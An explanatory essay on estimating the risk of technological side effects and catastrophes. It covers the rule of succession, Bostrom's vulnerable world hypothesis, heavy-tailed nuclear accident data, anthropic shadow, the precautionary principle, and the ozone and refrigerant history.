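### Where the rule comes from

Suppose someone rolls a red ball across a table so that it is equally likely to stop anywhere between the left and right edges, then rolls n blue balls in the same way. Each blue ball that stops to the left of the red one represents a technology with a serious side effect. The red ball's position represents the unknown chance of such a side effect. If it stops three tenths of the way from the left edge, for instance, each blue ball has a 30 per cent chance of stopping to its left.

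The forecaster cannot see the table but knows that s of the n blue balls stopped to the left of the red one. The n + 1 balls divide the table into n + 2 gaps. Some gaps are wider than others, but the forecaster has no reason to think that any particular gap is a wide one, so the next ball is equally likely to stop in any of them. Since s + 1 of the gaps are to the left of the red ball, the probability that the next ball stops there is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

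Letting the red ball stop anywhere with equal probability assumes a uniform prior, meaning that the forecaster considers every chance of harm from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely before seeing any evidence. Rolling all the blue balls in the same way makes the trials exchangeable, so the order of the results carries no information. The forecaster must also have chosen a sensible reference class, since the formula will produce an estimate from a bad one just as easily.

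Suppose that 30 of 100 past technologies had serious side effects. The rule puts the chance that the next one will at 31/102, or 30.4 per cent, almost the same as the plain proportion. Of 222 new drugs approved in America, three were withdrawn for safety reasons, so the rule puts the chance that the next one will be at 4/224, or 1.8 per cent.

The rule's assumption of exchangeability, that the order of the cases doesn't matter, is more important than its small correction to the proportion. If 25 of the 30 harmful technologies were among the first 50 and only five were among the last 50, designers or regulators may have learned from the earlier cases. A forecaster who used only the last 50 would get 6/52, or about 12 per cent. Because the rule ignores order, it gives no reason to prefer this figure or the one for the whole record. People who believe that harm is falling therefore have to reject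 the rule for the whole record and explain why the later cases are a better guide.

### No catastrophe so far

Now suppose that none of the 100 technologies caused a catastrophe. The rule gives 1/102, or about 1 per cent, for the next one. The chance that all of the next 100 are harmless is

101/102 × 102/103 × … × 200/201 = 101/201

because each number on the bottom cancels the same number on the top of the next fraction. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − 101/201, or about 50 per cent. (Someone who kept the chance at 1/102 throughout would get 63 per cent. The rule gives less because every further harmless technology lowers the estimate.) If the record were ten times as long, with 1,000 technologies and no catastrophe, the chance of at least one in the next 100 would be 100/1,101, or about 9 per cent.

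In general, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next m trials, after n trials without any, is

m/(n + m + 1)

So even on the rule's own terms, a clean record is reassuring only about a future that is short compared with the past.

However, the 50 per cent figure is sensitive to the choice of prior. The table shows what the same clean record of 100 technologies implies under different priors.

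| Belief before the first technology | Chance of catastrophe from the next one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every chance of catastrophe is equally likely | 1% | 50% |
| Chances near 0 or 100% are likelier than those in between (the "Jeffreys prior") | 0.5% | 29% |
| The chance is probably around 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 8% |
| There is a 50% chance that catastrophe is impossible; otherwise every chance is equally likely | 0.01% | 0.5% |

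The estimates for the next 100 technologies differ by a factor of a hundred, although all four forecasters saw the same history and calculated correctly. If 30 of 100 cases in the record had been harmful, the forecasters in the first, second and last rows would all put the chance of harm from the next technology at about 30 per cent. Only the forecaster in the third row, who began with a firm opinion, would still disagree.

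The uniform prior is also hard to believe for catastrophes. Before the first trial, when s and n are both zero, the rule gives a chance of 1/2. This implies that the first technology had an even chance of being catastrophic, and that the chance of getting through the first 100 safely was only 1 in 101. Hardly anyone believes that about early technologies such as stone axes and baskets, so the 50 per cent figure is probably too high, but we cannot tell from the clean record which other row to use.

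Laplace knew that counting past events was a poor substitute for understanding their cause. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years long, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but added that anyone who understood why it rises would be far more confident.

### Years, lives and dollars

Dividing history into larger or smaller pieces hardly affects the estimate if the forecaster divides the future in the same way. Someone who splits the 100 technologies into 1,000 smaller inventions, and expects another 1,000, gets 1,000/2,001, still about 50 per cent. The estimate depends on the ratio of the future to the past, and that ratio changes a great deal with the kind of unit counted.

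One toy model shows this by applying the rule to human extinction. It assumes that technology is the main threat in the next century and uses several measures of how much people have invented.

| What counts as one trial | Past trials | Trials in the next century | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year of the last 250 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
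| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of economic output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

The last row assumes that the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, so that the coming century produces almost ten times as much as the previous two and a half centuries. The model implies that a clean record can't justify much confidence if most technological development is still to come, which seems right.

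By contrast, the 90 per cent estimate comes from the assumptions. It uses a uniform prior over the chance that each billion dollars of output kills everyone, which implies that humanity had about one chance in 3.9 million of surviving this long. If the forecaster instead begins with a 50 per cent chance that technology cannot cause extinction at all, the estimate drops to about one in 4 million. This figure also comes from the assumptions, and it is absurdly low because the calculation counts every billion dollars of output, including bread and haircuts, as another test of whether technology can kill us.

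### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either always or unless something unusual prevents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom puts this down to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

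Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard had instead discovered a way to cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Any science student could then have destroyed a city. The harm from such a bomb would be intended, but Bostrom also counts technologies with harmful side effects as possible black balls, such as a profitable process that does disastrous damage to the whole world and is hard to regulate.

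The vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", roughly a world without strong preventive policing or global government. He counts harm as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

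An urn without black balls would have produced the same clean record, so the record does not show that people have been lucky. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending political liberty and technological progress, concludes that statistics cannot settle the hypothesis until people draw a black ball or empty the urn. This is slightly too strong, since every harmless draw is some evidence that black balls are rare, but that evidence is weak for a future much longer than the past.

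The essay's more important objection is that people don't draw inventions blindly or independently. Researchers can often tell that a line of work leads towards weapons. Bostrom allows for this by supposing that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour. Immediate uses are easier to foresee than distant ones. If a nuclear war killed billions of people, quantum mechanics would turn out to have been a black ball, but the essay points out that nobody would have predicted this when physicists were developing it.

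Some inventions make others safer, so draws from the urn are not independent. Better vaccines and protective equipment would make an engineered virus less dangerous, and Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability can close once people can afford an effective defence. The essay therefore argues that faster and broader invention would be safer than slow invention, provided that the urn contains a defence against each black ball.

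Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and the black ball does harm only if it comes out before the antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the chance of harm is 50 per cent. If they draw five at a time, the chance of harm falls to 28 per cent, because there is a 4 in 9 chance that the two balls come out together.

This argument depends on antidotes working as soon as somebody invents them. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. If those take three years, then inventing the virus and the vaccine in the same month still leaves three years of danger. Faster invention won't shorten that period unless it also speeds up the other steps. Some inventions also make others more dangerous. For example, cheap machines for making DNA increase the danger of knowing how a deadly virus is built.

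If inventions change each other's risks in these ways, the order of the draws matters, so the trials are not exchangeable. There is then no special reason to trust the rule of succession, whether its estimate is alarming or comforting.

### When a few events do most of the damage

Counting harms treats small and huge ones alike, which can be badly misleading if the distribution of damage is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) compare wealth, which is heavy-tailed, with weight, which is not. One person can own more than the poorest two billion people, but nobody weighs more than ten average adults.

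Nuclear power has a long enough record for researchers to study its tail. Most of the events in that record are malfunctions rather than side effects in the strict sense, but the mathematics is the same for both. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, analysed 99 events between 1952 and 2009 that either killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. They found that the chance of a loss of at least S followed a power law,

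Pr(loss ≥ S) = C/S^μ

where C is a constant and the tail exponent μ was about 0.7. Under this law, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Each tenfold step up in size therefore roughly doubles the contribution to total damage. When the exponent is 1 or less, the average loss is mathematically infinite. In practice, this means that the average of the recorded losses never settles down, because a new record-breaking accident keeps pulling it up.

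Sornette and his colleagues suggest that accidents grow in cascades, where each failure may set off a worse one. Suppose that each time a safety barrier fails, the next has a 20 per cent chance of failing too, and that each further failure multiplies the damage by ten. Losses ten times as large will then be one-fifth as common, which gives an exponent of 0.7. Engineers who forecast accidents by listing possible chains of failure can easily miss some of these cascades. Sornette and his colleagues compared such forecasts with the record and found that the forecasts had underestimated the frequency of losses above a billion dollars by a factor of about 100.

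Heavy tails make it easy to mistake a lucky record for a safe technology. With an exponent of 0.7, the chance that a given event exceeds 1,000 times the minimum loss is

1,000^−0.7 ≈ 0.8%

The chance that 50 events include none that large is 0.992^50, or about 67 per cent, so after 50 accidents about two industries in three would not have had a loss on that scale. Among losses below 1,000 times the minimum, the average is about 16 times the minimum. If the largest possible loss is a million times the minimum, the true average is about 145 times the minimum. These industries would therefore underestimate their average loss by a factor of about nine, even though their arithmetic was correct and 50 cases seemed like a decent sample.

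Later studies have revised the 2012 estimate of 0.7 for the exponent. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) expanded the data to 174 events and estimated an exponent of about 0.55 for accidents after 1980, which means an even heavier tail. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (Klar, 2023) reanalysed 216 events and estimated a range from 0.40 to 0.78. It found that the average loss is very probably infinite, although it is not clear that a single power law fits the data. The chance that 50 events include none above 1,000 times the minimum is about 80 per cent with an exponent of 0.78 but only 4 per cent with an exponent of 0.40, because a heavier tail makes huge losses more common.

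These studies pose a problem for the trend argument. Sornette and his co-authors found that the rate of nuclear events fell by about 70 per cent after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but they saw no significant change in how the losses were distributed. Wheatley and colleagues, with more data, found that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 the median loss became about 3.5 times smaller while the tail of the distribution grew heavier. Nuclear accidents had therefore become rarer and typically cheaper, but the costliest accident in the data happened in 2011. In the 2017 version of Wheatley and colleagues' study, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

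We also can't calculate the average yearly loss from the record alone, because the average depends on how bad the worst possible accident is. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if one could be ten times as costly. No accident that large has happened, so choosing between the two figures depends on engineering and geography, such as how many people live near a reactor.

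People may be able to make the largest accidents rarer by removing their causes. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, studied accident precursors, the smaller failures that could have led to something worse. They attribute 95 per cent of the risk to factors outside the plant's own systems, and calculate that designs aimed at those factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors. This figure is a model's prediction, and checking it against the accident record would take centuries, so for now the evidence for it has to come from engineering.

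Other harms have lighter tails. Klar also examines 2,167 large fire insurance claims in Denmark, for which the exponent seems to be between about 1.1 and 1.8. The average of such claims is finite, though estimating it well takes many years of data. So a forecaster can't assume that every technology has a tail like nuclear power's, and has to ask whether a given technology's failures can spread and multiply.

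### The anthropic shadow

A record with no catastrophes might also mislead because some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this observation selection effect makes people underestimate the worst risks.

In the simplest example from Ćirković and colleagues, there is a 50 per cent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets in this situation. About 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the 500 that do. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. An estimate based on these planets would therefore be 9 per cent, when the true chance was 50 per cent, 5.5 times as high. As the chance of survival approaches zero, the ratio of the true chance to the estimate grows without limit. They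 conclude that nobody should have any confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly have wiped us out.

Their examples are mainly natural disasters. Geologists will never find a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because no geologists would exist if one had. Astronomers can avoid this problem by counting asteroids instead of craters. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already made a similar argument after people worried that a particle collider might destroy the planet. They argued that the Earth's long survival does not show that such disasters are rare, and looked for an upper limit on their frequency that did not depend on that survival.

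The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that the historical record is biased in this way, and so does the online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow*. A second group of 1,000 planets, on which the chance of an eruption is only 10 per cent, helps explain why. About 900 of them have no eruption, and people survive on 10 of the other 100.

If you don't know which kind of planet you live on and your records contain no eruption, the chance that your planet is dangerous is about 36 per cent, because 500 of the 1,400 planets with such records are dangerous. Someone who had never heard of selection effects would get the same answer by comparing the 50 per cent chance of escaping an eruption on a dangerous planet with the 90 per cent chance on a safer one. People on dangerous planets tend to have misleadingly clean records, but there are fewer of these people,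 and the two effects cancel.

The algebra is short. If the chance of an eruption in each period is P and the chance of surviving one is Q, then the probability of seeing k eruptions in N periods and surviving them all is proportional to

P^k (1 − P)^(N−k) × Q^k

The last factor does not contain P, so if Q is known, it has no effect on the estimate of P.

This calculation treats your own survival as evidence. You could reply that you were bound to find yourself alive, so you should compare only the inhabited planets of each kind. Of these, 500 of the 550 dangerous ones and 900 of the 910 safer ones have clean records, which raises the chance that you live on a dangerous planet to 48 per cent. If nobody could survive an eruption, every inhabited planet would have a clean record, so the record would not be evidence of which kind you live on.

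The critics seem to have the stronger argument. If a prisoner faces fifty marksmen, hears them all fire, and survives, his survival is excellent evidence that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have observed his own death.

For most technological catastrophes, the dispute makes little difference. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of the population, would leave 85 per cent alive to record it, so we would almost certainly know if a technology had done this in the last few centuries. The effect could matter only for technologies that might kill everyone, and for these the choice of prior already creates more uncertainty.

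### Ruin and precaution

People still have to decide what to do when forecasters can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues argue that risks of ruin, meaning total and irreversible harm, call for a different decision rule from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each gain and loss by its probability and adds them up. That method works for a gambler only if they can recover from their losses and keep playing.

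One of their arguments is that a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin may look acceptable once, but anyone who accepts it and survives has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 such risks, the chance of ruin is 63 per cent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 per cent. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

That conclusion fails if the risk shrinks quickly enough. Suppose the first risk is 1 in 10,000 and each later one is 1 per cent smaller than the one before. The total chance of ruin then stays below 1 per cent, however many risks people take. Whether technological risks shrink like this depends on people learning from experience and finding antidotes in time.

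Their other argument is that ruin destroys the whole future, so its harm is infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which outweighs every finite benefit. They therefore propose a strict version of the precautionary principle. If an action might cause severe harm to everyone, its supporters must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

They mean the principle to apply rarely. They say it does not cover small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is local and well studied, and people can weigh it against the benefits. A heavy tail alone therefore does not trigger the principle. They argue that it does cover genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and breed with wild relatives, and because so many people eat them. This argument is less convincing. Maize, one of their main examples, can hardly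 reproduce without farmers, and they do not describe a plausible way it could ruin the world. If a vague possibility of global harm is enough, it is hard to see which widely used technology the principle would allow.

Treating ruin as infinite harm also makes it impossible to compare options by their expected harm if they all carry some risk of ruin. Even banning a technology carries some, because the technology might have stopped a pandemic. Taleb and his co-authors try to avoid this problem by treating the risk from natural variation as practically zero, since life has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. But this infers low risk from survival, a kind of inference that Ćirković and his colleagues distrust. If it is valid for nature, then our survival of our own inventions must also be some evidence that their risk is low, though much weaker evidence because the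 record is much shorter.

A more workable rule would be to choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin but cuts a pandemic's chance of causing it from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The total is about 2 in 1,000 with the technology and 3 in 1,000 without it, so forbidding it would be more dangerous. This rule keeps the most plausible part of the case for precaution, that no ordinary benefit can make up for losing everything, but it requires probabilities that a clean record does not provide.

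*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* describes several ways precaution could go wrong. A civilisation that stopped inventing would remain exposed to natural disasters. A ban may also restrain the wrong people. If governments outlawed a cheaper, laser-based way of enriching uranium, companies seeking fuel for power stations would obey, but states seeking bombs might not.

The essay's strongest objection is to global surveillance. Bostrom describes a system to protect the world from black balls in which everyone wears a device that constantly records sound and video, though he does not claim that it would be desirable overall. The essay replies that states caused the human disasters that came closest to his threshold. It cites the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and argues that a world government with such powers could commit massacres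 or enforce stagnation, and nobody outside it could stop it. By the standard of Taleb and his co-authors, a global and possibly irreversible form of government should need near-certain proof of safety.

These objections are much weaker against narrower precautions. Bostrom also suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own machines to make it. Such measures could slow some useful research, but people could repeal them if they did more harm than good.

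## Why technologies have side effects and which causes can be removed

The non-recurrence argument works only if people can understand and remove the causes of side effects. Some causes are specific to a design. The P-38 became uncontrollable in a dive because shock waves formed on its wing, and a flap fixed the problem without any change in pilots, companies or governments. Other causes come from the circumstances in which people invent, sell and use things. Inventors have limited knowledge, some of the harm often falls on people who neither sell nor use the product, and customers change their habits once they own it. Improving a design usually leaves these circumstances unchanged, so they can later cause a different harm.

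### Ignorance and error

In his 1936 paper, Merton gave five reasons why actions have consequences that nobody anticipated. People may not know relevant facts, or may reason badly from what they know. They may want an immediate result so much that they ignore later effects, or hold values that require an act regardless of its consequences. A public prediction may also change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought a very common error was to assume that what worked before will work again. A company makes this error when it calls a new chemical safe because earlier chemicals that passed the same tests did no harm.

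Artificial fertiliser is a clear case of ignorance causing a side effect. Shortly before the First World War, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. In *Is Technology our Enemy?*, an essay published by Bocconi University, the economic historian Joel Mokyr credits the process with half the nutrients in the world's crops by 2000. No one suspected until much later that nitrates washing off the fields would feed huge blooms of algae in coastal waters. When the algae die, bacteria consume them and use up the oxygen, leaving "dead zones" where fish can't live.

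Mokyr attributes such surprises to the "narrow epistemic base" of many inventions, meaning that people get them to work before they understand why they work. This fits many old remedies and materials but not Haber's process, which relied on the best physical chemistry of the day. Haber and Bosch understood their reaction well, but they lacked knowledge of rivers and seas, and another ten years of studying the reaction would not have supplied it.

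More research can remove some ignorance, but the psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave reasons why it can't remove all of it. As Healy summarises him, real systems have too many connected parts for any model to include, they change without anyone directing them, some of their parts are hidden, and people's theories about them may be wrong. For example, when one driver on a motorway slows down to look at an accident, the reaction of the driver behind depends on skill, mood and sobriety. Healy thinks we can do something only about the wrong theories. That seems too pessimistic, since satellites now measure ozone that was once hidden. But researchers find only what they think to look for, and Merton pointed out that it is sensible to stop looking when learning more would take more effort than it is likely to be worth.

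People also blame ignorance for harms that were known at the time. Mokyr writes that lead additives in petrol "eventually were found to be highly toxic". Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and in 1924, the year after leaded petrol went on sale, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died from making the additive. Public health experts warned about the exhaust soon afterwards. Companies went on selling leaded petrol for cars for decades, so the harm continued mostly because they lacked a reason to stop.

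### Costs that fall on someone else

An external cost falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. Suppose a factory's smoke does $5 million of damage a year, spread evenly over a million people, and a filter costing $1 million a year would prevent it. The filter is worth having, but even an owner who fully understands the damage saves $1 million by not fitting it, and no neighbour will go to court over $5. Similarly, a farmer who learns about dead zones still loses part of the crop by using less fertiliser, while the benefit goes to fishermen hundreds of miles downstream.

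Mokyr adds that external costs distort measurements of progress. When economists calculate productivity growth, they subtract the cost of inputs but treat clean air as free because nobody charges for it, so they overstate the growth. He recalls that *The Economist* once asked whether anyone would have adopted the internal combustion engine if its users had paid its full environmental cost from the start. A fair answer would also count the cost of manure from horses.

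The economist Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that an external cost does not by itself show that there is too much harm. If the people affected could bargain easily, they would settle on the least expensive solution, whoever had the legal right. A workshop with one annoyed neighbour might pay for thicker walls, or the neighbour might accept money to put up with the noise. Governments can also impose remedies that cost more than the harm. These are good reasons not to assume that whoever causes the harm should always stop. But such bargaining isn't possible when the harm falls on a million people or on people who aren't born yet.

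A tax, a ban or a liability rule can remove the incentive to cause a particular harm. Engineers can also remove it by making the clean product cheaper than the dirty one. But the incentive returns with the next product whose damage no rule yet covers, and lawmakers can hardly write a specific rule for damage nobody has noticed.

### Parts that fail in combination

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents even if everyone is competent. The parts of these systems can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three, so engineers can't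 test every combination.

Such accidents are malfunctions, but Perrow thought they were inherent in the system, as collisions are in ordinary driving. His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it moved, so the operators thought the valve had closed. Cooling water was escaping, but another instrument made them think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

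Regulators then required American plants to show operators whether the valve was actually open. That removed one cause of this accident, but other combinations of failures could still cause accidents, and every added safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest. Designers can do better by reducing complexity or coupling. In some newer reactors, for example, cooling water circulates without pumps, which gives operators days to respond instead of minutes.

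Perrow's critics deny that the accident at Three Mile Island was inevitable. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out in 2001 that the same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, where the operators had also cut back the emergency water. Engineers at the manufacturer had written memos about the danger, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. On this view, the accident resulted from an ordinary management failure. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and tightly coupled, and found very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and the authority of junior staff to halt an operation.

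The critics are right that particular accidents were preventable, but their examples don't show that an organisation can prevent every combination of failures for as long as it exists. A good safety record may be partly luck. Perrow's theory is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found every way a complicated plant can fail. But it gives no accident rate, so it is a poor guide to how often plants will fail, and decades without an accident would not refute it.

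### Users who change their behaviour

Edward Tenner, who made the estimate about car door locks, coined the term "revenge effect" for cases in which a technology undoes its own benefit. Farnam Street's *When Technology Takes Revenge*, a summary of his 1996 book, gives his example of how this differs from a trade-off. Safety equipment that raises air fares involves a trade-off. A rule making parents buy a separate seat for each baby would have a revenge effect if so many families drove instead that more children died.

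Some revenge effects come from people doing more of whatever has become easier. Household appliances raised standards of cleanliness, so people spent as much time on housework as before. Others occur when a technology moves a problem elsewhere, as when air-conditioned underground trains heat the platforms. Engineers can move the hot air somewhere better, but they can't stop people from wanting cleaner clothes by redesigning the washing machine.

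Widespread use can also cause side effects. In *Why Things Bite Back*, an interview in *Invention & Technology*, Tenner suggests that when enough cars have alarms, some thieves will stop breaking into parked cars and start threatening drivers with guns. This would happen even though the alarms work as intended, and a trial with a hundred cars would not reveal it.

In the same interview, Tenner cites antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer. Their early buyers tended to be risk-takers who used them to drive faster. Such drivers might have crashed often anyway, so their accidents are weak evidence about the brakes. A study of Munich taxis in the 1980s was a fairer comparison because the drivers worked for the same company. Taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and their drivers took corners more sharply.

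Later evidence is less discouraging. In 2009 the American road safety agency found that antilock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes but reduced crashes of all kinds by 6 per cent for cars. Drivers who feel safer may offset some of the benefit, though not necessarily all of it, and engineers can measure how much.

A more basic problem is that Tenner says he collected cases first and looked for a theory afterwards. His large collection shows that revenge effects happen in many fields, but not how common they are. It can also be hard to tell what a technology caused. Tenner links carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful wrist condition, to computer keyboards. But he also says that one newsroom can have several times the rate of another with the same keyboards and software, probably because of stress and relations with managers.

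Tenner claims that people often replace sudden harms with slow ones. For example, theatres hung asbestos curtains to stop fires, but asbestos turned out to cause cancer. People look for a remedy after a fire, but researchers may need years of statistics to detect a slow poison, and by then people rely on the material. The replacement can still be worthwhile if the slow harm is smaller. Tenner also cites the refrigerator, whose history is long enough to trace several remedies.

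### From poisonous refrigerators to the ozone hole

In the 1920s household refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride. All were poisonous, and some could burn or explode. In 1928 the General Motors engineer Thomas Midgley, who had earlier developed leaded petrol, and his colleagues found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were sold under the brand name Freon. Manufacturers then found other uses for CFCs, especially in spray cans, and by 1974 they were making roughly 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds.

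That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen when sunlight released chlorine from these gases high in the atmosphere.

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom from a CFC takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way, so even a trace of CFCs does damage.

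Understanding the mechanism let Molina and Rowland predict the danger but not its worst form. They expected the ozone layer to thin gradually, but in 1985 scientists first described a hole over Antarctica (Deutschlandfunk, *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten*, 2026). Reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds were speeding up the destruction there, and no model had included them.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. El Español's *2026 se prepara para que la capa de ozono siga 'curándose'* (2025) reports that the treaty has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than production fell. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term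 recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The last full international assessment, in 2022, expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the next full assessment will appear at the end of 2026.

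The ozone hole in any single year is weak evidence about this recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade, because the ring of winds around the pole was unusually large, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with as much ozone-depleting gas in the air as in 2000. His comparison is better evidence about the treaty than either year's ranking because it accounts for the weather.

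The old harm briefly recurred in the 2010s, when factories in eastern China illegally made a banned CFC for insulating foam. Scientists noticed the extra gas in the air, and the emissions fell again. South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track* quotes the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka, who warned that gas still trapped in the new foam could delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few more years. Because people can bring back a cause that was removed, someone has to keep monitoring for it.

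### The substitutes and their successors

The first substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). They still contain chlorine, but most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. Since the 2010s, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) have been replacing HFCs, especially in car air conditioning. The table gives approximate figures for a common gas of each kind. TFA is trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent chemical that some of these gases form as they break down.

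| Gas | Ozone damage per tonne (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming per tonne over 100 years (CO₂ = 1) | Lifetime in the air | Share that becomes TFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 12,500 | 100 years | none |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 2,000 | 12 years | none |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,500 | 14 years | 7–20% |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | less than 1 | 12 days | nearly all |

Replacing CFCs with HFCs reduced warming as well as ozone depletion, although people often describe warming as a new problem that HFCs created. CFC-12 warms the climate about eight times as much per tonne as HFC-134a. Scientists worried about growth in use, because using more than eight times as much HFC would have cancelled the climate benefit. Emissions of CFCs and related gases peaked in the late 1980s at the equivalent of roughly 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. HFC emissions were equivalent to about 1.2 billion tonnes in 2020 and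 were rising.

In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. Carbon News reports that 164 parties have ratified this change, known as the Kigali Amendment, and that it should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. The benefit depends on what factories actually emit. UNEP (2026), a report by the treaty's scientific panel, examines a gap in the global figures for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making HCFC-22. It also considers how much HFC-23 forms in the atmosphere from other chemicals.

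HFOs warm the climate so little because a double bond between two of their carbon atoms makes them break down within days. CFCs caused trouble because they were too stable, while HFO-1234yf causes it by breaking down quickly, which turns nearly all of the gas into TFA.

Other chemicals produced TFA before HFOs did, though. Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid*, used an atmospheric model to estimate how much TFA from HCFCs, HFCs and inhaled anaesthetics reached the ground. The amount rose from 6,800 tonnes in 2000 to 21,800 tonnes in 2022, doubling about every 13 years. Long-lived CFC replacements explained nearly all of the increase observed in the Arctic. At lower latitudes, the team found signs that HFOs had recently become a source too.

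It is still uncertain whether this is a serious side effect. EFCTC, a trade body for makers of fluorinated gases, has reprinted the relevant passages of the international assessments. EFCTC's *2018 Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion Update on TFA* reports that the assessors had "increased confidence" that TFA from these gases would do no environmental harm over the next few decades. The 2022 assessment, reprinted in EFCTC's *Scientific Assessment 2022*, says that concentrations in rain and seawater are generally well below known toxic levels, but that TFA could harm animals, plants and people and needs further evaluation. EFCTC notes that a United Nations panel still called the risk from current concentrations "de minimis" in 2024. In 2025 German authorities proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction because large doses had caused malformations in unborn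 rabbits.

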